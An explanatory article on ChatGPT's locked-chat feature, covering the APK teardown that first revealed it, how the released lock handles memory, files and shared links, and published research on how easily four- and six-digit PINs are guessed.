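# ChatGPT's locked chats, from hidden code to release

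## How ChatGPT stores chats, and why users asked for a lock

A locked chat is a conversation in ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, that the user keeps but hides behind a PIN or fingerprint check. The first evidence of the feature came on 21 August 2026, when Android Authority reported dormant text about it in the ChatGPT Android app (*ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing locked chats on 20 October.

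OpenAI is gradually releasing locked chats to personal accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, on the web, in the phone apps and in the new desktop app for macOS and Windows. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a locked chat does not appear in the regular history, the pinned chats or search. The user opens it with a four-digit account PIN or with the device's own authentication, such as a face or fingerprint check. The reason for wanting a lock depends on where ChatGPT keeps finished conversations.

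### Where a conversation goes

ChatGPT saves regular chats to the user's account on OpenAI's servers, so a conversation started on a work laptop also appears on the user's phone at home, and on the family tablet if it is signed in to the same account. The chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or, in a company's workspace, until the company's retention policy removes it.

The first place a chat appears is the sidebar, which lists recent conversations by title. OpenAI keeps this list short for speed (on Android it has held up to eight recent conversations since August 2026), but users can search for older chats. As OpenAI explains in *How do I search my chat history in ChatGPT?*, the search box matches keywords against the titles and contents of all past conversations, and a new conversation becomes searchable within a few minutes. Search finds only exact matches and does not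 cover text in canvas, ChatGPT's separate editing pane. Even with these limits, a curious relative could find a private conversation by typing "biopsy" or "lawyer".

ChatGPT's Memory function carries earlier information into later answers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources including past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail, the user's standing instructions, and "saved memories", which are details that the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT stored as useful. Memory was once much narrower, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that from 10 April 2025 it could draw on all of a user's past chats, at first for paying subscribers and from 3 June for free users as well.

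Memory can reveal what was said in a conversation without anyone opening it. Someone using another person's logged-in account can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about "me", and it will answer as though the owner had asked. ChatGPT also lists the sources for some answers, and if a source is a past chat, the reader may be able to open it from the list.

### The older ways to hide a chat

Before October 2026, a user who wanted to hide a chat could delete it, archive it, log out, or use a temporary chat from the start.

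Deleting a chat doesn't help a user who wants to read it again. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, the chat leaves the account immediately, and neither the user nor support staff can recover it. OpenAI schedules the underlying data for erasure within 30 days, with some exceptions. A saved memory is stored separately from the chat that produced it and can remain after the chat is deleted. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so can a file the user saved to Library or to Space, the area for files and pages that replaces Library on some accounts. A user who deletes a chat about a diagnosis may therefore lose the advice while the diagnosis stays in Memory.

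Archiving a chat removes it from the sidebar but doesn't delete it or hide it well. The chat still appears in search, and anyone using the session can find it under the data controls in Settings. OpenAI's instructions for opening it there don't include a password or PIN. The company also lists archived chats among the places users must clear to remove information ChatGPT remembers. It recommends archiving as a way to reduce clutter.

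Logging out closes off everything, including Memory, but users must then sign in again each time they return, and most people will not do that several times a day on their own phone. They could instead keep private matters in a second account. This became easier on 30 October, ten days after the lock arrived, when OpenAI began letting its phone apps hold two signed-in accounts, each with its own chats and memory. But the feature lets users switch accounts without signing out, so someone who borrows the phone could presumably switch too.

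A temporary chat never enters the history. By default, ChatGPT answers without Memory, the user's standing instructions or plugins (its connections to outside apps), and it creates no new memories. OpenAI does not train models on the conversation while it stays temporary. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular task, sends data to an outside service, that service may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

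Users cannot reopen an unsaved temporary chat from history after leaving it. Android Authority called this "Temporary Chat's biggest drawback" and presented the coming lock as a fix.

Six days after that article, on 27 August 2026, OpenAI went some way towards fixing it by other means. It added two controls:

- **Personalization.** Before the first message, the user can let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. The chat still adds nothing to Memory, and the user cannot change the choice once the conversation has begun.
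- **Saving.** The user can move a temporary chat into the history, which turns it into a regular chat.

Saving a temporary chat keeps a conversation that proved more useful than expected, but it also puts that conversation in the sidebar and in search, where anyone using the account can see it. Memory may then draw on it, and OpenAI may train on it if the account's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. The personalization control also has a drawback, since a person who borrows an open account could start a personalized temporary chat, ask ChatGPT about the owner, and leave no record in the history.

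### Why a strong login does not help

A better password protects an account only at sign-in, as does multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from another device. The app then keeps the session open, and the next time somebody taps the icon, it goes straight to the chats. The phone's lock screen is a separate barrier, but in the case that worries people, the owner has already unlocked the phone, perhaps so that a child can look something up. The child can then open the chats without passing either check. One user made the same point in the forum thread *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, adding that ChatGPT offered no automatic log-off.

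Two other OpenAI settings sound as if they might fill the gap. Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI announced on 30 April 2026 in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), protects sign-in and account recovery. It replaces passwords with passkeys (cryptographic credentials held by a device or password manager) or physical security keys, and it turns off recovery by email and text message. Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services, so that an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or file has fewer ways to extract the user's data.

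The first of these is designed to stop a remote thief from taking over the account. It also shortens sessions, as OpenAI describes in *Advanced Account Security*, so someone who borrows a phone has less time to get at the chats, but they can still read them while the session lasts. Lockdown Mode is even less relevant to a borrowed phone. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it changes neither Memory nor the ability to share a conversation. OpenAI offered it first to organizations, in February 2026, and extended it to personal accounts in June.

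### What users asked for

Users had been describing this gap to OpenAI since at least April 2025, mostly on the company's community forum. Their posts show that some people wanted a lock, but not how many, since people who write feature requests are self-selected and the threads are small. The opening post of *Request for Folder-Specific Password Protection and Custom Password for "Delete All Chat" Option*, for example, drew six likes. The posts also don't show that OpenAI built the lock because of them. They are useful because they describe more varied situations than the phrase "private chats" suggests.

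An early request came from a user who goes by Unique Sitender. In *Confidential Security Suggestion to Enhance User Privacy in ChatGPT*, Sitender reported emailing the idea to OpenAI on 5 April 2025, five days before Memory began to draw on all past chats. Sitender was already more worried about what ChatGPT could reveal than about the list of conversations. Since the phone app stays logged in, a relative or friend could type or speak as the owner and get confidential answers. Sitender wanted ChatGPT to check the speaker's voice or ask for a passphrase before revealing anything personal.

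Families come up repeatedly. Safieh, in *Request: Private Chats with Face ID / Passcode for Shared Devices*, described relatives who use one device or one account, where one of them wants to keep a conversation about mental health from the others. Another forum member answered that OpenAI's terms forbid sharing an account and that each relative should have their own. That disposes of the shared account, though not of the shared device. J.E., in *Please Add a Chat Lock to Protect Important Conversations*, wrote as a ten-year-old who shared a family account and whose chats sometimes got deleted or changed by accident. J.E. wanted privacy, but also a lock in the other sense, one that stops people from breaking things. (The minimum age in the terms that Safieh's critic quoted is 13.)

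More often, the owner has willingly handed over the phone. Geula, in *Feature request: Lock individual chats with Face ID/PIN*, had in mind a child, friend or colleague who wants to ask ChatGPT a quick question. Soheil, in *Private Locked Conversations in ChatGPT*, was thinking of spouses and coworkers, and proposed that a locked chat show a generic title, since the title alone can reveal a lot. At work, chats can be exposed without anyone touching the device. The user schnehowebking, in *Feature Request: Hidden Chats, Archive, and Secure Conversation Management*, pointed to screen sharing, which can show a sidebar full of client names to the whole meeting. Hadeel, in *More digital privacy!*, raised the lost or stolen phone, a harder case because a thief has time to look through the chats and no reason to respect the owner's privacy.

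Users proposed several remedies. Geula and Soheil asked for locks on single chats. Others preferred a hidden place to put them. *Feature Request: Face ID-Protected Private Folder for Chats*, by emilyanntessier, asks for one or more private folders whose contents would stay out of search until the owner unlocked them. The most detailed proposal, *Feature request: Vault Chats for sensitive retained conversations* (17 April 2026), rejects the existing options because archiving "is not a security boundary", temporary chat loses the history, and logging out or keeping separate accounts is "awkward and not realistic for normal use". The proposed vault would have its own unlock step, lock itself after a period of inactivity, and let users decide whether its contents fed Memory.

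Locks of this kind let the owner keep lending the phone. But as Sitender had seen, a borrower who can't open a locked chat can still ask ChatGPT questions that it answers from Memory. In *Feature Request: PIN Protection for Chat History and Memory*, Khamis, a user in Kuwait, imagined someone at an open session asking ChatGPT to summarize the owner's life. Khamis therefore wanted ChatGPT to require the PIN for any answer that relied on stored memories or long-term history, as well as for access to the chats.

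The user who opened the *App Lock* thread had the same worry but asked for a lock on the entire app, like those in banking apps, that would engage when the user closed the tab or left it idle. This is the most complete protection proposed in these threads, but a guest could not use ChatGPT at all. *Feature Request: Private Projects / Conversations with Independent Locking* proposes a "Guest Mode" that would let a guest use ChatGPT freely while private conversations, files and memories were unavailable. Leaving the mode would require a fingerprint or PIN. The request describes the danger as "not a hacker breaking into an account" but a person using a device that its owner has deliberately unlocked.

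OpenAI's representatives did not dispute any of this. One told Geula that archiving and temporary chat were the closest workarounds, but that neither was the same as a lock. In a brief, friendly reply to the request for a whole-app lock, OpenAI said it would pass the request to the product team and had no timeline to share.

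## What the hidden code showed, and how much of it came true

Android Authority reported several paragraphs of dormant text. Reporters find such text through an APK teardown, in which they open an app's installation package and search it for signs of unreleased features.

### How a teardown works

An Android phone installs an app from a file called an Android package, or APK. According to *Application fundamentals*, on Google's Android Developers site, the package is an archive of everything the app needs when it runs, including its code, images, screen layouts and text. If the app comes from Google Play, Google's servers make a package to suit each device, so two phones may receive slightly different files for the same version. The user can copy the file from the phone to a computer and open it.

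Opening an APK takes little skill because it uses the same ZIP format as ordinary compressed folders. Android Developers' *Analyze your build with the APK Analyzer* describes Google's own viewer, which lets programmers browse the folders in a package, read its text in each language and inspect its code.

Text is the easiest part to understand, because Android programmers normally keep it apart from the code. Google recommends this in Android Developers' *App resources overview*, so that developers can maintain the wording separately and provide it in several languages. Each piece of text, called a string, has a name. In an example from Android Developers' *String resources*, the string named `hello` contains the text "Hello!", and a screen displays it by referring to that name. A reporter who opens the list of strings can therefore read a feature's labels and explanations in plain language.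 The code is harder to understand, partly because developers often run it through software that replaces meaningful names, such as `MainActivity`, with single letters.

Most strings in an established app belong to features that users already have. To find the new strings, a reporter can extract the lists from two successive versions and look for entries that appear only in the later one. The APK Analyzer can also compare two packages, but mainly to show which files have grown.

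Many companies send unfinished work to the public but keep it switched off with a feature flag, also called a feature toggle. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) gives the example of a search function that has an old method and a new one. Each time the function runs, the program checks a variable and uses the new method if the variable is true, or the old one if it isn't. The developer can set the variable in the code or on a server that the app checks. An earlier study cited in the paper found the practice at 13 of 19 software companies.

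Flags let programmers add a half-finished feature to the code they all share without holding up the next update. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) also mentions using them to run experiments on live traffic and to quickly withdraw changes that cause trouble. If the developer controls a flag from a server, they can also turn a feature on for some users before others without releasing a new version of the app.

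OpenAI's gradual release of locked chats would fit this last arrangement, though that is only an inference from how the release looks from outside. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* tells users who cannot find the "Lock chat" option that the feature may not have reached their account yet. If OpenAI did hold the switch on its servers, nobody could have learned from the package when the company planned to turn the feature on.

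Dormant code can also be left over from an old feature. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues recount how Knight Capital, a US financial firm, accidentally reused an old flag in 2012, reactivating a function that had been idle for eight years. The firm lost nearly $400 million in the 45 minutes it took to stop the system. A reporter who finds inactive code therefore has to ask whether the developer is preparing a feature or has abandoned one. Text that first appears in the latest version is better evidence of an upcoming feature.

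### What Android Authority found

Karandeep Singh Oberoi and a contributor credited as AssembleDebug found the text in version 1.2026.230 of the ChatGPT app. They reported it in Android Authority on 21 August 2026, printing the strings alongside their interpretation.

The strings resemble a short help page of questions and answers. A locked chat's title and content would no longer appear in the regular sidebar, history or search results, and the user would need a PIN or fingerprint to open it. Even after being opened, the chat would stay locked until the user made it a regular chat again.

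According to the text in the hidden code, ChatGPT could use memories from both regular and locked chats when answering in a locked chat. Messages sent after the user locked a chat could influence answers in other locked chats, but not in regular ones. Locking a chat would not remove anything ChatGPT already remembered.

OpenAI had also prepared an explanation for users of how locked chats differed from temporary ones. Locked chats would stay in the account behind an "Account PIN" and create memories separate from the general memory, while temporary chats would leave no history and no memories "unless you choose to save them to your chat history". The option to save temporary chats did not exist yet, but OpenAI added it on 27 August, so this part of the hidden text came true within a week.

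The two writers said they did not know exactly what the feature would look like and were inferring how it would work from the strings. The amount of text led them to suggest that a launch might be "fairly imminent", but they warned that OpenAI could change its plans and might never release locked chats.

OpenAI's release notes for 21 August do not mention locked chats. They list better plugin recommendations, faster loading of long conversations on the web and some small changes to the phone apps. The Android changes required version 1.2026.216 or later, so they were already available in an older version than the one with the strings. The omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans, because release notes mostly list what users can now do, and nobody could lock a chat yet.

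### How much a string can prove

The strings showed that someone had written an explanation of locked chats and that OpenAI had included it in a public version of its app. Others could check this by opening the same version. The text also looked too finished for a passing experiment, since a team testing a rough idea has little reason to write answers to users' questions.

None of this could show whether or when OpenAI would release the feature. The strings could not settle the design either, because a developer can rewrite them in any update. They revealed least about security. OpenAI could tell users that a PIN protects a chat if the app merely covered the conversation with a PIN screen, if a server sent the conversation only after receiving the right code, or if encryption kept out even OpenAI. These designs would stop very different people. And because ChatGPT stores chats on OpenAI's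 servers, some of the protection might depend on software there, which a teardown of an Android package cannot reach.

Other outlets repeated the find with varying care. David Nield's TechRadar article, *ChatGPT might soon let you lock your most sensitive chats*, relies on Android Authority's discovery, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Nield writes in the opening summary that it is "not clear" how locked chats would work with memory, and further down that it is "possible" that only other locked chats would refer to what a user says in a locked one. Android Authority had already published OpenAI's text on this point, which was much more definite: new messages could personalize other locked chats, "but not regular chats".

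Some doubt was fair, because a string describes an intention and nobody outside OpenAI had tested the behaviour. But much the same doubt applied to the string about hiding chats from the sidebar and search, which came from the same explanatory text and which Nield called a "pretty conclusive summary" of how the feature would end up working. Nield was right that the separation would matter only for users who had Memory turned on, a detail the published strings left out.

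A count of how many teardown predictions come true would help to show how likely the feature was, in August, to be released, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest thing is an anecdote about Jane Manchun Wong, who looks for hidden features in well-known apps. According to Android Authority's *Spotify reportedly working on several new features, including a sleep timer* (2019), the features Wong had uncovered in apps from Instagram, Facebook and Google all eventually reached users. That is a striking record, but it belongs to one person, who could choose which discoveries to publish.

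Press coverage probably makes teardowns look more reliable than they are. When OpenAI released locked chats, *ChatGPT's latest feature will keep your chats shielded from prying eyes* (McNeal, 2026) reminded Android Authority's readers that the site had found evidence of the feature in August. If OpenAI had quietly dropped the feature, the site would have had no obvious occasion to revisit its prediction.

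Research on feature flags does not show how often hidden features are released. Tërnava traced the flags in two large open-source projects: Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for software developers. In Kubernetes, developers added 603 flags over eight and a half years and removed 448. In GitLab, they added 3,442 over five years and removed 3,038. These figures are not success rates, because developers are supposed to delete a flag once its feature is finished and stable, but may also delete one because they have given up on the feature. Some of the changes in Kubernetes were only tidying, such as putting the list in alphabetical order.

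The same study is more useful for judging timing, because it measured how long flags last. The median was 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. Research cited by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues found a similar backlog in Google's Chrome browser, which is closer to a consumer app like ChatGPT. Developers intend release flags to be short-lived, but 53% of Chrome's were still there after more than ten releases. These figures suggest that old flags are a poor guide to a developer's current plans, though they do not measure how long features stay hidden, since a flag can remain after its feature launches. A teardown prediction also has no date at which it counts as wrong, since a feature that has not appeared after six months may still appear after twelve.

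The option to save a temporary chat, which appeared in the ChatGPT strings, is documented as having come true. The strings also included the promise "You can lock any saved chat", which did not come true. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that users cannot lock archived chats, group chats or chats with scheduled tasks, among others.

### Sixty days later

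OpenAI released locked chats 60 days after the Android Authority report. The table compares the strings published in August with the feature as OpenAI, Tronco and McNeal describe it.

| Subject | Strings published on 21 August | Released feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Out of the regular sidebar, history and search | Out of regular history, pinned chats and search | Correct |
| PIN | An "Account PIN", with no length given | Four digits, tied to the OpenAI account | Correct, with detail added |
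| Other ways to open | Fingerprint | Face ID, Touch ID or device unlock on supported phones and tablets | Correct, but broader |
| New memories | Available to other locked chats only | The same, if Memory is on | Correct |
| Earlier memories | Remain after locking | Remain after locking | Correct |
| Which chats | Any saved chat | Several kinds excluded | Wrong |
| PIN reset | No information | Deletes all locked chats | Not revealed |
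| End-to-end encryption | No information | None | Not revealed |

The strings were most accurate about the basic design. OpenAI kept the separate memories, the most unusual part of the plan and one that TechRadar had treated as uncertain. The wider choice of unlocking methods is unsurprising, since Face ID and Touch ID are Apple's names for face and fingerprint recognition and OpenAI had little reason to use those names in its Android app. On the web and desktop, users unlock their chats with the PIN alone, according to the launch announcement that McNeal reproduces.

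The short introduction's claim about "any saved chat" was too simple, because the product had exceptions. The August text doesn't show whether OpenAI found technical reasons for them during development or knew about them all along and left them for the help page.

The two facts at the bottom of the table, both missing from the August article, matter more to anyone deciding whether to rely on the lock. A user who resets a forgotten PIN permanently loses every locked chat, and the lock doesn't add end-to-end encryption, which would prevent OpenAI from reading the conversations. Oberoi and AssembleDebug had compared the separate memory to a "sandbox" for sensitive information, which fits the memory rule but could suggest a stronger barrier than OpenAI built. The package may have contained a warning about resets that Android Authority did not print, or OpenAI may have written one later.

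OpenAI's own publicity had the same gaps at launch. Its announcement on X on 20 October covered the PIN, the other ways to unlock a chat and the separate memory, but neither the announcement nor that day's release notes mentioned the deletion or the lack of end-to-end encryption. To learn about those, users had to follow the link to OpenAI's help page, where the warning about resetting the PIN is in bold.

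## What happens when a chat is locked

Suppose a user wants to lock a regular chat titled "Biopsy results". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Locked Chats feature sounds great for privacy*, the user opens the three-dot menu at the upper right of the chat window, selects "Lock chat" and confirms. ChatGPT then asks for the four-digit account PIN, or has the user choose one if they have never set it.

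When a user locks a chat, ChatGPT moves it to Locked chats, under Projects, the part of the sidebar where users group related conversations. The chat's title and contents no longer appear in the regular history, pinned chats or search, so a relative who searches for "biopsy" won't find a locked chat about one. Other chats on the same subject stay where they were. If the user had also asked ChatGPT to draft an email to their employer about the biopsy, the search would still find that chat until the user locked it too.

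After a chat is locked, its title may still appear for a while in search and on other devices where ChatGPT is running, according to The News International's *ChatGPT Locked Chats* (2026). The article gives no duration, so someone who locks a chat on a phone may want to check the family tablet before handing it over.

OpenAI warns that the sidebar may still show "Locked chats" while hiding the titles inside, so an onlooker could tell that the user has something to hide without seeing what it is.

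Some users had requested locks for single chats, and others had requested private folders. The design combines the two. Users lock chats one by one, and all the locked chats go in the same place, behind the same PIN. McNeal compares it to the locked folder in Google Photos.

OpenAI's release note and The News International explain how to lock an existing conversation, but neither mentions starting a new one inside the locked area. If users can't do that, every private conversation begins in the regular history and stays there until the user locks it.

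### Opening a chat and unlocking it

A locked chat keeps its locked status when the user opens it to read or send new messages. To open one, the user goes to Projects > Locked chats, enters the PIN or uses device authentication on a supported phone or tablet, and picks the chat from the list.

According to The News International's instructions, the user enters the PIN before choosing a conversation, so the PIN opens the whole area for locked chats. Someone who opens a chat about a biopsy to show it to a partner may also reveal the titles of other locked chats.

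The user can select "Lock now" to hide the titles again. On phones, access also expires automatically after the user spends one minute outside the Locked chats area or away from the app. A user who leaves the biopsy chat for two minutes to book an appointment in another app will have to authenticate again on returning. The "Vault Chats" request had proposed a similar automatic relock. The News International mentions no time limit for a locked chat that stays open on the screen.

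The one-minute figure comes only from The News International, which published it the day after the release without naming a source. The article's description of the menus and PIN reset matches OpenAI's help page, so the figure is credible, but OpenAI's release notes don't include it. The article doesn't cover how soon ChatGPT relocks the chats on the web or in the desktop app. On a shared computer, selecting "Lock now" is safer than relying on closing the tab.

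To unlock a chat, the user opens it and selects the unlock option. ChatGPT returns it to the regular history, though it may take a while to reappear in search. The News International doesn't say whether a chat that came from another project goes back to that project.

The user can also permanently delete a locked chat from its own menu. Since that menu is inside the locked area, the lock should give some protection against the accidents that J.E., the ten-year-old on a family account, had complained about. A sibling would need the PIN to delete or change the conversation. The exception is a PIN reset, which deletes every locked chat.

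### Plans and devices

OpenAI lists seven plans with locked chats: Free, Go, Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu. Its general release note of 20 October names only the first four, but OpenAI publishes separate notes for its organizational plans. The *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced the feature on the same day, as did the Business notes, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Business Updates & Release Notes*, part of a site that collects software companies' announcements.

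The lock is available on the web, in the phone apps and in the new desktop app. On desktop, it works in Chat mode, which is for ordinary conversation, and, with some exceptions, in Work mode, which is for longer jobs such as making documents and spreadsheets.

The release is gradual on every plan, so people with the same subscription may have received the feature at different times. OpenAI's release notes list no changes to locked chats in the ten days after launch.

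Voice, the function for talking to ChatGPT aloud, works in locked chats on the web and in the phone apps, for accounts that have it, but not in the desktop app. Someone at a computer can therefore continue a locked chat by voice only in a browser.

### Chats that users can't lock

The list of exceptions to "any saved chat", the promise in the August strings, is fairly long. Tronco gives the fullest version, and adds "among others", so there may be more:

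- temporary chats
- archived chats
- group chats, which several people take part in
- chats that a user created from someone else's shared link
- chats with scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT carries out at set times
- chats with meeting recordings
- conversations in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers
- local Work conversations, which run on the user's own computer and not in OpenAI's cloud
- all conversations in ChatGPT for Healthcare.

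OpenAI says the Codex exclusion also covers conversations in the cloud. Neither Tronco nor McNeal gives reasons for any of the exclusions.

Some of these restrictions are easy to work around. A user who saves a temporary chat should then be able to lock it, and a user can take a chat out of the archive before locking it. In both cases, the chat appears in the regular history until it is locked, and anyone looking at the sidebar could see it.

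Group chats and chats with meeting recordings can't be locked, which is a bigger gap because they often contain other people's confidences as well as the user's. For example, a manager who has recorded a difficult meeting with an employee can't lock the chat that contains the recording.

Chat locking is not available in ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate version of ChatGPT for health-care organizations. A patient on a personal plan can still lock a regular chat about a diagnosis.

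If the "Lock chat" option is missing, the conversation may not qualify, or the feature may not have reached the account yet. Checking the menu of a plain text conversation with no tasks or recordings attached should show which.

### Files

A conversation about a biopsy probably has the pathology report attached, and hiding the conversation would achieve little if anyone could still open the report elsewhere in the account. The place to check for the report is Space, the file area OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026.

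According to Tronco, ChatGPT protects files that the user uploads or creates in a locked chat along with the conversation, and hides them from Space until the user unlocks the chat. Files that the user had already saved in Space before adding them to the chat remain available there. A pathology report uploaded straight from a phone into the locked chat is therefore hidden, but if the user had first saved the report in Space and attached it from there, anyone using the account can still open it without the PIN.

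This description leaves out files uploaded before the chat was locked, which may be the most common case, since users lock conversations that already exist. Such a file wasn't, strictly speaking, uploaded "within a locked chat", and it wasn't in Space before the user added it to the conversation either. OpenAI may well hide it when the user locks the chat, since the rule is meant to keep a chat and its files together. But Tronco's wording doesn't establish this, so a user with a sensitive attachment should check Space after locking the chat.

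Users may also have material in storage that they didn't deliberately save. Since 22 September, for example, ChatGPT has automatically saved the flashcards it makes to the user's library. If our user had asked for flashcards to learn the terms in the pathology report and later locked the chat, the same question would apply to the cards as to the uploaded file, and their title could be just as revealing. The Meetings plugin, which takes notes during calls, also saves its summaries in Space.

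Users can share a space with other people, so a file that stays in a shared space after the user locks a chat presumably stays available to those people. Colleagues could then still open a document even though the lock hides the discussion of it from someone who borrows the owner's laptop.

These rules now affect more people than they did at launch. Space was at first available only to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users, on the web and in the desktop app. On 20 November OpenAI began extending it to Plus users worldwide, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*. Tronco explains how files are treated only for Space, so Library, which other accounts still use, may not work the same way. It would be odd, though, if OpenAI hid a locked chat's files in one and showed them in the other.

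### Shared links

A user can share a ChatGPT conversation by creating a link to a copy of it. Tronco reports that anyone with the link can still view that copy after the user locks the conversation, and that the user has to delete the link separately to stop this. ChatGPT does not update the copy with messages the user sends while the chat is locked.

If our user had sent a sister a link to the biopsy chat before locking it, the sister could still read the original explanation of the report, and so could anyone she had forwarded the link to. She would not see the questions the user asked after locking the chat. Tronco doesn't say whether the user could add those later messages to the link after changing the chat back to a regular one.

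A shared link survives when the chat is locked, though the user may reasonably assume that the conversation has disappeared everywhere because it is gone from the sidebar. Deleting the link before locking the chat prevents further access through it, but readers may keep any text or screenshots they have already saved.

OpenAI used to offer an option that let people find shared ChatGPT conversations through Google, without getting the link from the owner. It ended the option in 2025 after users complained. Tronco also recalls that in July 2026 many seemingly private conversations with Claude, the assistant made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, turned up in Google's search results.

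Locking a chat leaves any shared copy online and only keeps later messages out of it. A lock would therefore have done little for the ChatGPT users whose shared conversations people could find through Google in 2025. OpenAI responded by making shared conversations harder for strangers to find, but anyone who already has a working link can still open the conversation.

### Notifications and exports

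OpenAI's release notes don't cover how locked chats affect notifications, and neither do McNeal or The News International. Phones can display notifications while locked, so if ChatGPT announced a finished answer with the chat's title, such as "Biopsy results", the notification would reveal what the chat lock is supposed to hide. ChatGPT might instead show a neutral message or nothing. Until OpenAI documents this, the cautious choice is to turn off the app's notification previews in the phone's settings.

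The same sources don't specify whether a data export, the copy of their conversations that users can download from ChatGPT, includes locked chats. If it does, the downloaded file could contain the biopsy conversation in readable form, without PIN protection. If it doesn't, users who rely on exports as backups will be missing their locked chats.

Some users may need to know at short notice whether an export includes locked chats. Three days after the launch, OpenAI announced a seven-day grace period for people whose employer or university requires them to move out of a personal ChatGPT workspace, and suggested that they export their conversations during that time. The announcement doesn't mention locked chats, so anyone in this position would be wise to check that the exported file includes them before giving up the old workspace.

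## The PIN, the fingerprint and the reset that deletes

ChatGPT accepts only the account PIN on the web and in the desktop app, so a laptop's fingerprint reader can't open locked chats. On a phone, the user can turn on device authentication after setting the PIN, according to *ChatGPT* (2026), a report from the German technology news site WinFuture.

Since the PIN belongs to the account, someone who watches the owner type it on a phone can use the same four digits on the family tablet. OpenAI says the PIN isn't tied to a workspace either, so someone with personal and company workspaces under one account has the same PIN for both.

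WinFuture adds that once users have locked one chat, they can start new ones directly in the Locked chats area, so a private conversation doesn't have to begin in the regular history. It also reports that in a browser, access ends when the user reloads the page or closes the tab. For phones, it gives the same one-minute limit as The News International.

### Guessing four digits

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible combinations. If the owner picked one at random, someone who tries ten different PINs has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and someone who tries a hundred has a 1% chance. Finding it takes about 5,000 attempts on average.

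Most people don't pick PINs at random, though. In 2011 the app developer Daniel Amitay published *Most Common iPhone Passcodes*, an analysis of 204,508 codes that people had chosen for one of Amitay's iPhone apps, whose lock screen closely resembled the phone's. The ten most popular codes made up 15% of them. They included 1234, 0000, 2580 (down the middle of the keypad) and 5683, which spells "love". Ten well-chosen guesses would work about 150 times as often against people like these as against people with random PINs.

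*A Birthday Present Every Eleven Wallets?* (2012), by Joseph Bonneau, Sören Preibusch and Ross Anderson, gave the first published estimate of how hard it is to guess the PINs people choose for bank cards. Banks don't release their customers' PINs, so the researchers used the iPhone codes in Amitay's data and a large set of four-digit sequences from leaked website passwords. They used a statistical model to identify what drove people's choices, such as dates and keypad patterns. They then surveyed more than 1,100 bank customers about how they had chosen their PINs, without asking for the PINs themselves, and combined the answers with the model.

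The researchers estimated that a competent thief who tried PINs based on the victim's birthday could use a card from one in every 11 stolen wallets. If banks banned obvious PINs such as 1234, the figure would be one in 18. A ban has a limited effect because banks can't exclude every date, and the thief can read the victim's birthday on their identity card.

The people most likely to pick up an unlocked phone at home don't need the identity card, because they already know the owner's birthday, the children's birthdays and the year of the wedding. The bank study may therefore understate the danger from family members. However, it also rests on estimates, and people may choose PINs differently for ChatGPT than for a bank card. There is no published data on the PINs people choose for locked chats.

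Users can avoid the problem by picking the PIN with a random number generator. A service can also refuse common PINs, but the launch coverage doesn't mention whether OpenAI does so.

### Why a limit on attempts matters more than two extra digits

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible combinations and a six-digit PIN has a million. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), Philipp Markert, Daniel Bailey, Maximilian Golla and colleagues tested how much the two extra digits improve security. They asked 1,220 people to choose a four- or six-digit PIN on their own smartphones, as if for unlocking the phone. They then simulated an attacker who tries the most likely PINs first and can make only 10, 30 or 100 guesses.

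The six-digit PINs were little or no safer than four-digit ones against this attacker, and in some cases they were easier to guess. Two more digits add 990,000 possible codes, but the attacker can try only ten. The attacker's success depends on how many people choose the ten most obvious codes, and many people asked for six digits choose 123456.

Markert and colleagues also tested lists of forbidden PINs. The iPhone warns users who pick one of 274 common four-digit codes, but the researchers found that a list of this size brought little or no benefit, since many people chose another predictable PIN instead. A list of 2,740 PINs made guessing harder but frustrated participants. The researchers suggested forbidding about 10% of all PINs, or roughly 1,000 four-digit codes.

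A later experiment, *"The Same PIN, Just Longer"* (2022), by Collins Munyendo, Philipp Markert, Alexandra Nisenoff and colleagues, tested what happens when a company makes its users move from four digits to six. Its 1,010 participants chose a four-digit PIN and then a six-digit one. The longer PINs were at best marginally safer against 10 to 30 guesses, and many participants had just added two digits to their old PIN. In the group that fared worst, which had been told it was setting up a new device, an attacker who knew the old PIN could guess over 25% of the new ones within ten attempts. If OpenAI moved to six digits, a partner who had once seen the four-digit PIN could guess the new one more easily.

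A limit on attempts protects even a short PIN if the owner chose it well. The table shows how well a random PIN resists guessing at different rates.

| Attempts allowed | Random four-digit PIN | Random six-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in total | 0.1% chance of success | 0.001% chance of success |
| Five an hour | 83 days to try them all | 23 years to try them all |
| One every five seconds, by hand | 14 hours | 58 days |
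| Ten a second, by a program | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Without a limit on guesses, a program would find a six-digit PIN in just over a day at most. With a limit of five guesses an hour, trying every four-digit PIN would take nearly three months of access to the victim's account. Extra digits help when the PIN is random, as the table shows, but only a limit on attempts stops a determined guesser.

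The limit also has to apply to the whole account. If ChatGPT counted wrong PINs separately on each device, a guesser could use up the attempts on the phone and continue in a browser. If the app stored the count, reinstalling it might reset the count to zero. The count is safest on OpenAI's servers, where a borrower can't tamper with it.

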